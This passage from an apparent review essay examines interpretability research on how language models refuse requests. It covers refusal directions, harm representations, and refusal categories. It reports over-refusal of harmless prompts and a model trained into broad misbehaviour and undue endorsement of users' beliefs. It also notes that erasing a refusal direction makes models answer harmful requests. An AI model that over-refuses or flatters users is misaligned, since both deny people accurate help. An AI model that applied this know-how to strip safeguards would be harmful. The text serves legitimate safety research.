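The developer needs to know that the mistake starts in a separate detector inside the network, because they can retrain that detector on its own. If they know only about "kill", they may fix that word and miss "shoot" and "execute". If they know only that the harmful-request feature was active, they may weaken it, and the assistant will start to answer requests about weapons.

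The auditor wants to predict what the model will do. Kinney and Lombrozo prove that for someone whose only aim is to give accurate probabilities for an effect, the value of the lost information equals the amount lost. An auditor predicting which of its three replies the original toy assistant will give therefore loses 0.5 bits by using "harmful, or not" in place of the three groups of request. The auditor also needs to know about new kinds of harm, such as poaching. A complete list of past requests and replies would not help with that, despite its detail, but evidence about what activates the harmful-request feature might.

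The user's explanation describes the wording in detail and leaves out the network. The developer's covers the network in detail but not the particular word, so these explanations don't form a scale from coarse to fine.

A single report for all three would need more detail than a report for any one of them. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, gives the example of a 32-pound picture that falls from a hook made to hold 20 pounds. "It weighed more than 20 pounds" is enough to explain the fall. But the weight also affects the cost of shipping and whether one person can lift the picture, so recording 32 pounds once is more convenient than using a different description for each effect. Woodward agrees that explaining several effects together can require a finer description.

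### Whether any explanation would do

If the purpose decides which explanation is good, any explanation may seem good for somebody. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection in 1987 to Bas van Fraassen, who held that the context determines what is relevant to a why-question. They argued that without limits on relevance, anything could explain anything.

Harding and colleagues answer that an explanation has to cite a cause. Learning that a man takes birth control pills might make someone less surprised that he isn't pregnant, but the pills aren't why he isn't. They also discuss an older example in which a doctor attributes a road death to bleeding, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend. All four cite parts of the same causal history, and which part is useful depends on the audience.

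This rules out false explanations, but true ones that serve a dubious purpose are harder to judge. Suppose the toy assistant's maker tells customers that the assistant refused the question about the stalled process because its harmful-request feature was active. This is true and sounds reassuring, but customers will probably conclude, wrongly, that the request was harmful. The explanation serves the company, but on this account its quality depends on what it does for the listener, and it misinforms the customers. The choice of detail may also reveal the speaker's priorities, as Kinney and Lombrozo's *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value* suggests for everyday causal claims.

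An explanation can also help the listener too much. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon would benefit from learning exactly which wordings the detectors miss. The explanation would serve that person's purpose very well, but the developer has good reason to withhold it. So calling an explanation good in this sense doesn't imply that anyone should give it.

Once we fix the purpose, much of the rest is objective. Whether the word "kill" caused the refusal and whether changing it would get the question answered are facts about the assistant. If we know what a person already knows, what they can do and how much they care about each result, we can calculate whether a missing detail would change their choice. The answer should be the same for two people who are alike in these respects, even if one of them would like a different answer.

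Explanations can also be judged without reference to who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its steps closely match the activations at each layer of the model. An explanation that predicts every output fails this test if it describes the wrong steps. But the test doesn't determine the right level of detail, because a complete record of the activations would match perfectly and help none of the three people who asked about the refusal. Faithfulness limits which explanations are acceptable, and the choice among them depends on the purpose.

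The pluralist view is easiest to abuse when researchers choose the purpose after they have seen the explanation. For example, researchers who find a "harmful request" latent that is active only on requests about weapons and fraud could claim that they meant to explain only refusals of those two kinds of request. To prevent this, researchers can state beforehand which behaviour they want to explain, what decision the explanation should support, and how much lost information they will tolerate.

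## Whether switching a behaviour on and off explains it

The developer who has to repair the toy assistant needs to know which part of the network to change. The obvious way to find out is to change a part and see whether refusals start or stop. Most of the evidence that a single feature explains refusal comes from experiments like this. They show that a feature can control refusals, but they don't by themselves show that it explains a refusal that happened without intervention.

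### One direction in thirteen models

The single-feature account of refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each model, they used the usual subtraction to find many candidate directions at different layers and tokens, then kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

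Adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their scores on most standard tests hardly changed, but they scored lower on a test of truthfulness that includes questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so the direction may carry something besides refusal.

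Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call their work an existence proof and warn that the finding may not hold for untested models, especially larger ones. The finding does seem to extend to other designs, since *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a single rotation of the activation space turns an ordinary model's refusal direction into one that controls refusal in a model without attention heads.

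This was a real discovery, since refusals to write a phishing email and to describe a nerve agent could easily have depended on unrelated parts of the network. But it is less clear what we can conclude from it about a particular refusal.

### Four claims that an intervention can support

Someone who says that the refusal feature explains refusals may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence from the 13 models |
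|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Adding the feature produces a refusal | Strong |
| Necessity | Without the feature, the model does not refuse | Strong, as an average over the tested requests |
| Normal use | When nobody intervenes, the model refuses by way of this feature | Some, mostly from one small model |
| Uniqueness | No other feature does the same job | None |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think that researchers often treat evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another, and they use refusal as their example. If we can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, those activations contain information about refusal, but an earlier layer may have caused both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but it may not work on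 unfamiliar requests, and other mechanisms may also affect refusal. A third kind of claim is that one particular reply would have been different if the activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues put claims of necessity in this last group, which they think needs the most support.

One study classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. It calls these "potential gaps" because words such as "encodes" have no fixed causal meaning.

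Claims about what caused a single outcome are easier to test in a neural network than in a patient or an economy, because the researcher can rerun the same request with the feature removed. The result still depends on what replaces the feature's value, such as zero or its average, and on what else stays fixed.

Even a feature that passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency may be only part of the cause. Suppose the toy assistant has two harm detectors, A and B, and each equals 1 on harmful requests and 0 on others. The table shows what happens under three possible refusal rules when a researcher changes only A.

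| The assistant refuses when | Harmful request, A lowered to 0 | Harmless request, A raised to 1 | Harmless request, A raised to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is above 0.5 | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| A + B is above 0.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A + B is above 1.5 | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

If the researcher only tests A at 0 and 2, the results are the same whether the model refuses when A is above 0.5 or when A + B is above 1.5. A looks necessary and sufficient under both rules, although B matters just as much as A under the second. Raising A to 1, its value on real harmful requests, causes a refusal under the first rule but not the second. If the model instead refuses when A + B is above 0.5, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B can cause the refusal without it.

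### Many directions that control refusal

Uniqueness now looks false. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, which contains every direction one can make by combining a few basis directions b in amounts λ that are never negative:

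direction = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

The basis directions are at right angles, so a two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The cones held up better in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

A cone of directions that all produce refusals is, by itself, weak evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose the model has only one real refusal direction, which runs through the middle of a two-dimensional cone, at 45 degrees to each edge. Pushing the activations along either edge also moves them along the real direction, by about 71% of the size of the push. Every direction in the cone could therefore produce refusals, even though the model uses only one of them.

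Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested for independence separately. They found that erasing one direction could change how strongly another appeared in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. So they introduced a stricter condition, which counts two directions as independent only if erasing either leaves the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still controlled refusal. In one Gemma model, the effects of several such directions also partly added up, as expected if they influenced refusal in different ways.

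This undermines the case for calling any one of them *the* refusal direction. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found was singled out because refusals start when researchers add it and mostly stop when they erase it. If other, independent directions pass the same test, passing it can't show that a direction is the only one. The original experiments still show that refusals depend on that direction, much as they depend on A when the rule is "A + B is above 1.5". Wollschläger and colleagues add that using the same target replies in all their searches may have hidden further mechanisms, and that they can't rule out other regions. The number of refusal directions may also depend on the kind of refusal, since Joad and colleagues found different directions for different categories.

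### Whether the model normally uses the feature

There is some evidence that models use the original direction when nobody intervenes. In the smallest of the 13 models, activations aligned with it much more closely on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues also found that the attention heads that contribute most to it normally take their information from the user's instruction. When the researchers added the direction to harmless requests, they used the average difference between harmful and harmless activations, so the size was realistic. But they measured this difference at one token and added it at every token, which would not happen naturally.

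The evidence for the newer directions is weaker. Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the model ever uses them and found specially optimised text that changes how strongly one of them appears, but ordinary requests may never affect it in the same way.

An intervention can also produce the right output by a route that the network never takes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three internal units. Units 1 and 3 both copy the input, but only unit 3 affects the output. Unit 2 is always zero, but the output would respond if it were not. The following numbers fit the example:

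| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output (2 × unit 2 + unit 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input is 1, with one direction copied from the run on 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row, the researcher copies only the part of the activations that lies along the direction "unit 1 plus unit 2". This adds 1 to both units, and the output becomes 3, as if the input had been 3. The intervention works by activating a unit that is normally inactive. Unit 3 carries the input to the output, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that this direction does.

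*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so researchers have nothing to check their methods against.

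One way to test whether an intervention has altered a state that the model uses is to check whether later steps change accordingly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, against about 2% after comparable control edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was computing with the altered value.

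Ordinary steering did worse on a related test. Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The steering vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of a reference intervention, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between runs where the model had been shown the task correctly and runs where it had not. Steering at that typical size did almost nothing. Copying in the natural activations at a single layer also had less than 2% of the effect of copying them in at all later layers. These two cases show that a feature set to an unnatural strength can produce a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature for it. They were chosen because steering worked well in them, so they don't show how common the problem is.

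A feature may be able to cause a behaviour and yet have played no part in it on a particular occasion. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses this problem in a case unrelated to refusal. OpenAI researchers had trained a model to give inaccurate health information, and it had begun to misbehave more broadly. In earlier work, they compared such a model with its original version and looked for the latents whose activity differed most. But these latents need not cause the misbehaviour, because training may change many things that have nothing to do with it.

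Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead compared good and bad replies by the same model to the same prompts, using 35 pairs. For each reply, they estimated the contribution of every latent:

contribution ≈ effect of a small increase in the latent on the log probability of the reply × (latent's value − its average value)

Suppose a small increase in one latent has an effect of 0.5 per unit, but the latent is at its average value. Its estimated contribution is zero, although raising it could have caused the reply. Another latent has an effect of 0.1 per unit but is 4 units above its average, so its estimated contribution is 0.4. These estimates assume that the effect per unit stays about the same over this range, which isn't always true.

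The 100 latents whose contributions differed most between bad and good replies were then tested by steering. More of them could increase or reduce the misbehaviour than of the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. The result was the same for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

One latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", is most active on heated political writing. In their steering tests, it raised general misbehaviour by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent they tried. Steering it is therefore a powerful way to control the model, but because it promotes both behaviours, citing it does little to explain why a model endorsed a user's belief rather than misbehaving in some other way.

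### Harmfulness first, refusal second

A test similar to the one Shih and colleagues used exists for refusal. If a model has an internal state that means "this request is harmful", changing that state should also affect the model's answer when it is asked whether the request is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried this on two Llama models and one Qwen model in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025).

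They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token before the reply. They focused mainly on the model's mistakes, because harmfulness and refusal normally go together. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered looked like other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused looked like other harmless ones. Just before the reply, the activations instead reflected whether the model was going to refuse. As in *HARC*, the two positions gave different directions. Their similarity was about 0.1 in one of the Llama models, where 1 would mean identical directions.

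Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. In the newer Llama model, the harmfulness direction did so 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

To separate the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction can't simply favour agreeable words, because it produces refusals on ordinary requests. A change in the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful would explain both effects. The refusal direction seems to influence the reply without changing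 that judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, later ran a similar test on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed a third of the replies in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction seemed to work at first, but the effect disappeared in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size.

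If the harmfulness feature comes before the refusal feature, changing the first should also change the second. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for latents that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They interpreted the latents that mattered in every category, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, as refusal latents, and those specific to some categories as representing kinds of harm. Reducing the activity of the harm latents made the refusal latents much less active just before the reply. Doing the same to a random set of latents 100 times as large had a far smaller effect.

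Yeo and colleagues only considered latents whose directions were close to the refusal direction, so they may have missed other causes. Their labels also depend on which categories a latent served, and some latents had no clear meaning. Still, the experiment gives better evidence of the order in which features act than a test on the output alone, because it follows the effect from one internal feature to another.

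*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a multilingual model. The model represents harm in its middle layers, similarly in English and several Indian languages. The change that accompanies a refusal becomes large only in the late layers and is nearly at right angles to the harm direction.

### Explaining the refusal or restating it

Suppose a car stops at a crossing and a passenger says it stopped because the brakes engaged. This is informative if the alternative was that the engine had failed, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the driver stopped at this crossing and not the previous one.

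"The model refused because its refusal feature was active" has the same strengths and weaknesses. It rules out some alternatives, such as a separate filter having replaced the model's reply, and it lets an engineer predict what would happen if the feature changed. But researchers chose the feature because it controls refusals, so we should expect it to be active when the model refuses. The explanation doesn't help anyone predict whether a new request will activate the feature, and it barely explains why the model refused one request but answered another.

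The measures of fit from the section on proportionality don't reveal this weakness, because a feature can score almost perfectly just by being close to the output.

"The model refused because it represented the request as harmful" says more, and it can be false. The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest the following patterns:

| Case | Harmfulness feature | Refusal feature | Likely explanation of the reply |
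|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | Active | Active | The model represented the request as harmful |
| Harmless request, refused | Usually inactive | Active | Something other than harmfulness, such as a violent word |
| Harmful request, answered | Often active | Inactive | The representation of harm did not lead to a refusal |

The refusal feature matches the reply in every row, so it can't distinguish a justified refusal from a mistaken one, but the harmfulness feature can. Zhao and colleagues found that when a model refuses a harmless request, such as explaining how to "kill the lights", it usually still represents the request as harmless. A developer who assumed the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one would try to correct its judgement of harm, which was already right.

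This difference has a practical use. Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that classifies requests by the model's harmfulness representation and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. On harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, their monitor was correct 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3. A monitor based on the refusal feature would be less useful for finding mistaken refusals, because that feature is active on them too. The harmfulness representation also barely changed when they trained a model to accept harmful requests.

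The multilingual model represents harm similarly across languages but refuses at different rates, so harmfulness doesn't explain why it refused a request in one language and answered it in another. The explanation must lie between the middle layers, where the model represents harm, and the late layers, where it forms the refusal.

"Harmful" may also be the wrong description of the representation that leads to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson took matched pairs of requests that lead to opposite moral judgements and copied selected parts of the activations from one to the other. In OLMo-3, copying 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, while a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. This suggests that OLMo-3's refusals depend on harm rather than moral wrongness in general, though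 42 pairs are too few to be sure. In Llama-3.1, the moral directions reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. So "the model represented the request as harmful" seems to leave out something that Llama's refusals depend on, even if it is about right for OLMo-3.

Researchers can also look earlier in the model's computation for what led it to represent a request as harmful. In a small exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, adding a latent for infectious disease made the model refuse a question about testing a new bacterium in the laboratory. Its reply mentioned the danger of creating a pathogen, whereas adding the refusal direction produced a refusal with a different meaning. The researchers had written the prompts to be borderline and did not expect the method to work as well on others. The infectious-disease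 latent explains why the reply mentioned pathogens better than harmfulness does. It may be more detail than needed to explain why the model refused at all, depending on whether other topics lead to refusal in the same way.

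## Whether different refusals have the same cause

A model's replies alone can't show whether its refusals of questions about pathogens have the same cause as its refusals of questions about weapons or fraud. In 2026 several groups examined the internals of models to compare refusals involving different kinds of harm with one another and with refusals unrelated to harm, such as those of unanswerable questions.

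### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared eleven categories of request that a model should decline, using three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Harm and policy | Unsafe requests in general; requests that raise safety concerns; hate speech; help with crimes; inappropriate topics; professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give |
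| Limited abilities | Tasks the model can't perform, such as transcribing audio; questions that treat the model as a person |
| Not enough information | Incomplete requests; questions with no definite answer |
| "Over-refusal" | Prompts from XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them |

The last category has a misleading name. Joad and colleagues meant it to capture mistaken refusals of harmless prompts, but according to their appendix, they built it from the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so it is better to treat it as another set of harmful requests.

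They found a direction for each category by the usual subtraction, then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, typical pairs had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, but some pairs were much more similar and others much less.

| Pair of categories | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Hate speech and inappropriate topics | 0.86 |
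| Tasks the model can't perform and questions with no definite answer | 0.80 |
| Help with crimes and tasks the model can't perform | 0.48 |
| Help with crimes and incomplete requests | 0.40 |
| Unsafe requests in general and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

When the researchers built several directions from different prompts in the same category, the average similarity between them was above 0.95, so the low figures are not sampling noise.

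A similarity of 0.5 may mean very little here, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. The average activations for harmless prompts, requests for help with crimes and incomplete requests form the corners of a triangle, and the two refusal directions are the sides that start at the harmless corner. If the three corners are equally far apart, the angle between those sides is 60 degrees, and its cosine is 0.5. So criminal and incomplete requests could have directions with a similarity of 0.5 even if they were no more like each other than either is like a harmless prompt.

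The directions for hate speech and crime are too similar to explain in this way. Both sets of prompts came from the same collection, which may have raised the similarity, but safety requests from a different collection gave a direction nearly as close to both (0.88 and 0.89). These categories of harm therefore seem to belong together.

In an informal experiment on Llama-2-7B, which gave each kind of harm its own harmless prompts, the directions for different harms were less alike. The directions for weapons and cybercrime had a similarity of 0.63, and those for self-harm, privacy breaches and fraud had similarities of 0.71 to 0.79 with one another, but the similarity between weapons and fraud was only 0.35. The experiment used only 20 harmful prompts for each kind, so this is weak evidence, but it is the pattern one would expect if "harmful" covered two kinds of thing, as "jade" covers jadeite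 and nephrite.

### Steering along each direction

The eleven directions differ much less in their effects. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With strong steering, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. They conclude that the directions work like a single control that makes the model refuse more prompts of every kind.

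That conclusion depends partly on the steering strength. Once a model refuses nearly every prompt, its behaviour looks the same whichever direction caused the refusals. At lower strengths, the directions for harm and policy raised refusals faster than the directions for limited abilities and missing information.

The reason the model gives for refusing does vary. The researchers steered each model on harmful prompts that it already refused, and a language model sorted the new refusals by their reasons. When they steered Gemma along the direction for tasks it can't perform, all of its refusals cited its limited abilities. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. A model steered in these ways and asked how to steal money from an old lady might reply that it has no body, or that it doesn't understand the question. Most of the harm and policy directions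 produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen. In Llama, for example, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person led most often to safety refusals.

The directions might reflect only the topics of the prompts, so Joad and colleagues rewrote some prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and rebuilt the direction, the number of refusals that cited ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewritings towards safety added only 4 to 7 safety refusals each, and two others had no effect. Topic alone therefore doesn't determine the direction, but rewriting the prompts changed the reasons for refusal only some of the time.

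### Changing the reason while the refusal stands

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked more closely at wording. They used ten prompts that ask Gemma-2-9B to reveal things about itself, such as its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts). Gemma usually declines these requests by talking about being a language model. They then added the direction that leads from ordinary requests to harmful ones, and counted words and phrases from a list of safety-related terms, such as "dangerous" and "illegal".

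Gemma still refused in more than 80% of cases, but in different words. The count rose from 2.55 per 100 tokens without steering to 7.11 with the added direction at its natural size and 10.37 at twice that size. Random directions of matched size gave counts between 1.13 and 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the steered model answered that it could not provide information that might harm others.

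Each measurement used only ten prompts, so the exact figures mean little. One prompt accounts for much of the unsteered average, and half of the prompts had no safety words before steering. The list of safety words also includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals. The opposite experiment, which steered harmful requests with the direction for questions about the model, had a much smaller effect. Khindkar and Povarova also found the main result in a smaller Gemma model, but it was weaker there, and steering more easily made the output incoherent.

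Even so, the experiment gives reason to be cautious about treating a model's stated reason for refusing as evidence of the cause. The prompts about the system prompt stayed the same, and the model cited harm only because the direction was added. A refusal that mentions harm may therefore have a different cause.

The researchers also found signs of separate causes. Removing the latents most associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests but not of questions about the model. Removing the latents most associated with questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions, with almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests. However, evasive replies replaced some of the refusals to questions about the model, so the model disclosed little more than before.

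### A shared core of latents

Many directions have the same effect, which suggests that the categories have something in common inside the network. Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation in a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of the three layers they checked, between 878 and 893 latents appeared on all eleven lists, which they call a reusable core. The remaining latents on the lists belong to one or a few categories, such as one for threatening messages and another for requests to draw a picture.

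This overlap probably exaggerates how much the categories share. All but one of them again used the same harmless prompts, so any latent with low activation on those prompts is more likely to appear on nearly every list. The lists are also very long. Khindkar and Povarova report an average of about 91 active latents per token for their autoencoder, which comes from the same collection. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many latents that rarely respond to either set of prompts, and these could recur on every list for reasons unrelated to refusal. Some latents in the core also seem to respond to different things in different categories. A language model labelled one of them "missing input" when given examples from all the data, but "malware and doxxing requests" when given only examples about crime.

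The researchers read the latents at the token just before the reply, where the model has largely settled whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's representation of harm is clearest earlier, at the end of the user's instruction. So even if different refusals do share a core of latents, that core may be only a last step that several separate causes have in common. The ablation results are consistent with this, because erasing a direction taken from safety refusals removed most safety refusals but left many refusals of unanswerable, incomplete and impossible requests in place.

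### Not knowing and not being allowed

The triangle problem disappears if each kind of refusal has its own harmless prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts on this principle. In each set, the prompts have the same form and topic, but the model should refuse one for lack of knowledge and another for safety, and should answer the other two. For example, all four prompts in one set ask how to find a phone number:

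| | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named neighbour | The management office of the user's building |

The researchers tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and after extra training to refuse both kinds of request. They count these as six models, but the six come from only three families. They kept only the sets on which all six gave the intended replies, so the cases they studied are unusually clear.

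They built two directions:

knowledge direction = average activation on unanswerable requests − average activation on their answerable versions

safety direction = average activation on unsafe requests − average activation on their safe versions

The similarity between the directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, and stayed high in later layers. Because the directions have no harmless prompts in common, this similarity is better evidence of something shared than the figures for the eleven categories.

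It also leaves room for differences. If two directions of length 1 have similarity s, one can split each of them into a part along the line midway between them and a part at right angles to that line:

shared part = √((1 + s) / 2)

separate part = √((1 − s) / 2)

Son and colleagues report that, for similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, the shared part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the separate part a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths are calculated from the similarities, so they aren't additional evidence, but they show that each refusal can have a sizeable component of its own even when the similarity sounds high.

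In the last layers, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separates legal and privacy words, which are linked to safety refusals, from words about what is currently available, which are linked to knowledge refusals. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason.

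### Testing whether findings about one refusal hold for another

Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. They trained one to separate unsafe requests from their safe versions, then tested it on unanswerable requests and their answerable versions. They trained another on the knowledge prompts and tested it on the safety prompts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the three original models; guessing would give 50%.

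| Training prompts → test prompts | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety → safety | 81.8 | 81.6 | 85.6 |
| Safety → knowledge | 84.7 | 80.5 | 85.9 |
| Knowledge → knowledge | 94.7 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge → safety | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

Across all six models, accuracy was 0.80 to 0.86 from safety to knowledge and 0.58 to 0.63 from knowledge to safety. Two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, gave similar results, as did another 125 matched sets based on XSTest.

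This test can measure projectibility, since it checks whether findings about one kind of refusal hold for the other. This interpretation goes beyond what Son and colleagues claim. On this reading, "request that the model should refuse" is projectible in only one direction. The classifier trained on safety prompts does about as well on knowledge prompts as on safety prompts, but the one trained on knowledge prompts does much better on those than on safety prompts, where it is only a little better than guessing.

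This is probably because each unanswerable request in the knowledge prompts mentions something that doesn't exist or that nobody can check, so a classifier can do well by detecting unfamiliar names. Unsafe requests offer no such easy clue, so a classifier trained on them has to rely on something more general. Even if this explanation is wrong, studying how a model admits ignorance is unlikely to show how it refuses harmful requests.

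The results are also some evidence against the idea that the model commits to refusing first and chooses the grounds later. The gap between the two transfers already appears in the early layers, so the activations differ by type of refusal long before the model chooses its words. However, a classifier only shows what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information. Steering gives some evidence that the directions play a causal role, since adding either one made all three retrained models refuse more, but the effect was strong in Llama and weak in Gemma.

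Researchers could run the same test within the category of harmful requests by training a classifier on weapons and fraud and testing it on self-harm. High accuracy whichever topic is held out would be good evidence that "harmful request" is more than a convenient name.

### Refusals that are mistakes

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) examines whether these mistaken refusals have the same cause as correct ones. It studies harmless tasks that involve sensitive text, such as judging whether the sentence "How to kill a person?" is positive or negative in tone.

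For each task, they calculated one direction for correct refusals of harmful requests and another for mistaken refusals. They then measured how much of each set a single direction could capture. The figure would be 100% if all the directions in a set were the same.

| Model | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

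In Llama, correct refusals largely share one direction and mistaken refusals don't. In the other two models the gap is only 4.3 and 6.2 percentage points, so it would be wrong to treat the Llama result as general. Maskey and colleagues also describe the finding about mistaken refusals as weaker outside Llama.

How often Llama refused harmless requests depended heavily on the task. It refused 37% of requests to translate and 28% of requests to judge sentiment, but less than 2% of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle the words. The activations for these mistaken refusals were close to those for answered requests with the same task, not to those for refused harmful requests. Erasing the direction for harmful refusals reduced correct refusals by a larger proportion than mistaken ones.

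Evidence from other models is mixed. In a side experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 between the direction for mistaken refusals and the direction for correct ones, which is low for two directions that start from the same kind of harmless prompt. Maskey and colleagues measured 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B. These experiments used different prompts, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models.

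Zhao and colleagues found that models usually represent wrongly refused requests as harmless, which suggests the same conclusion as the Llama result. If wrong refusals do depend on the task, a developer would have to correct them task by task.

### A general feature with specific inputs

These comparisons all used open models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, whose richer circuits might separate the categories further. Arditi and colleagues' original refusal direction worked in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they did not compare kinds of refusal.

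Some evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. Researchers traced which features contributed to its replies and found features for specific kinds of harmful content, which are active mainly in the kind of ordinary text a model is first trained on. These feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are active mainly in conversations between a user and an assistant. The model seems to have formed the general features during its later training as an assistant, by combining concepts it already had.

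This arrangement lies between the two designs for the toy assistant, since separate detectors feed into a shared stage. But that stage represents harm and comes before the refusal, so the refusals share more than a last step. Whether the model refuses a new kind of harm would depend on whether any existing detector responds to it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline questions it can't answer through a quite different mechanism from the one behind its refusals of harmful requests. Features for being unable to answer are active by default when the model is acting as an assistant, and features for familiar people or subjects suppress them. The model therefore declines a question about an unknown person because nothing has suppressed the default. Its refusal of a harmful request may be worded similarly, but it happens because harm features have become active.

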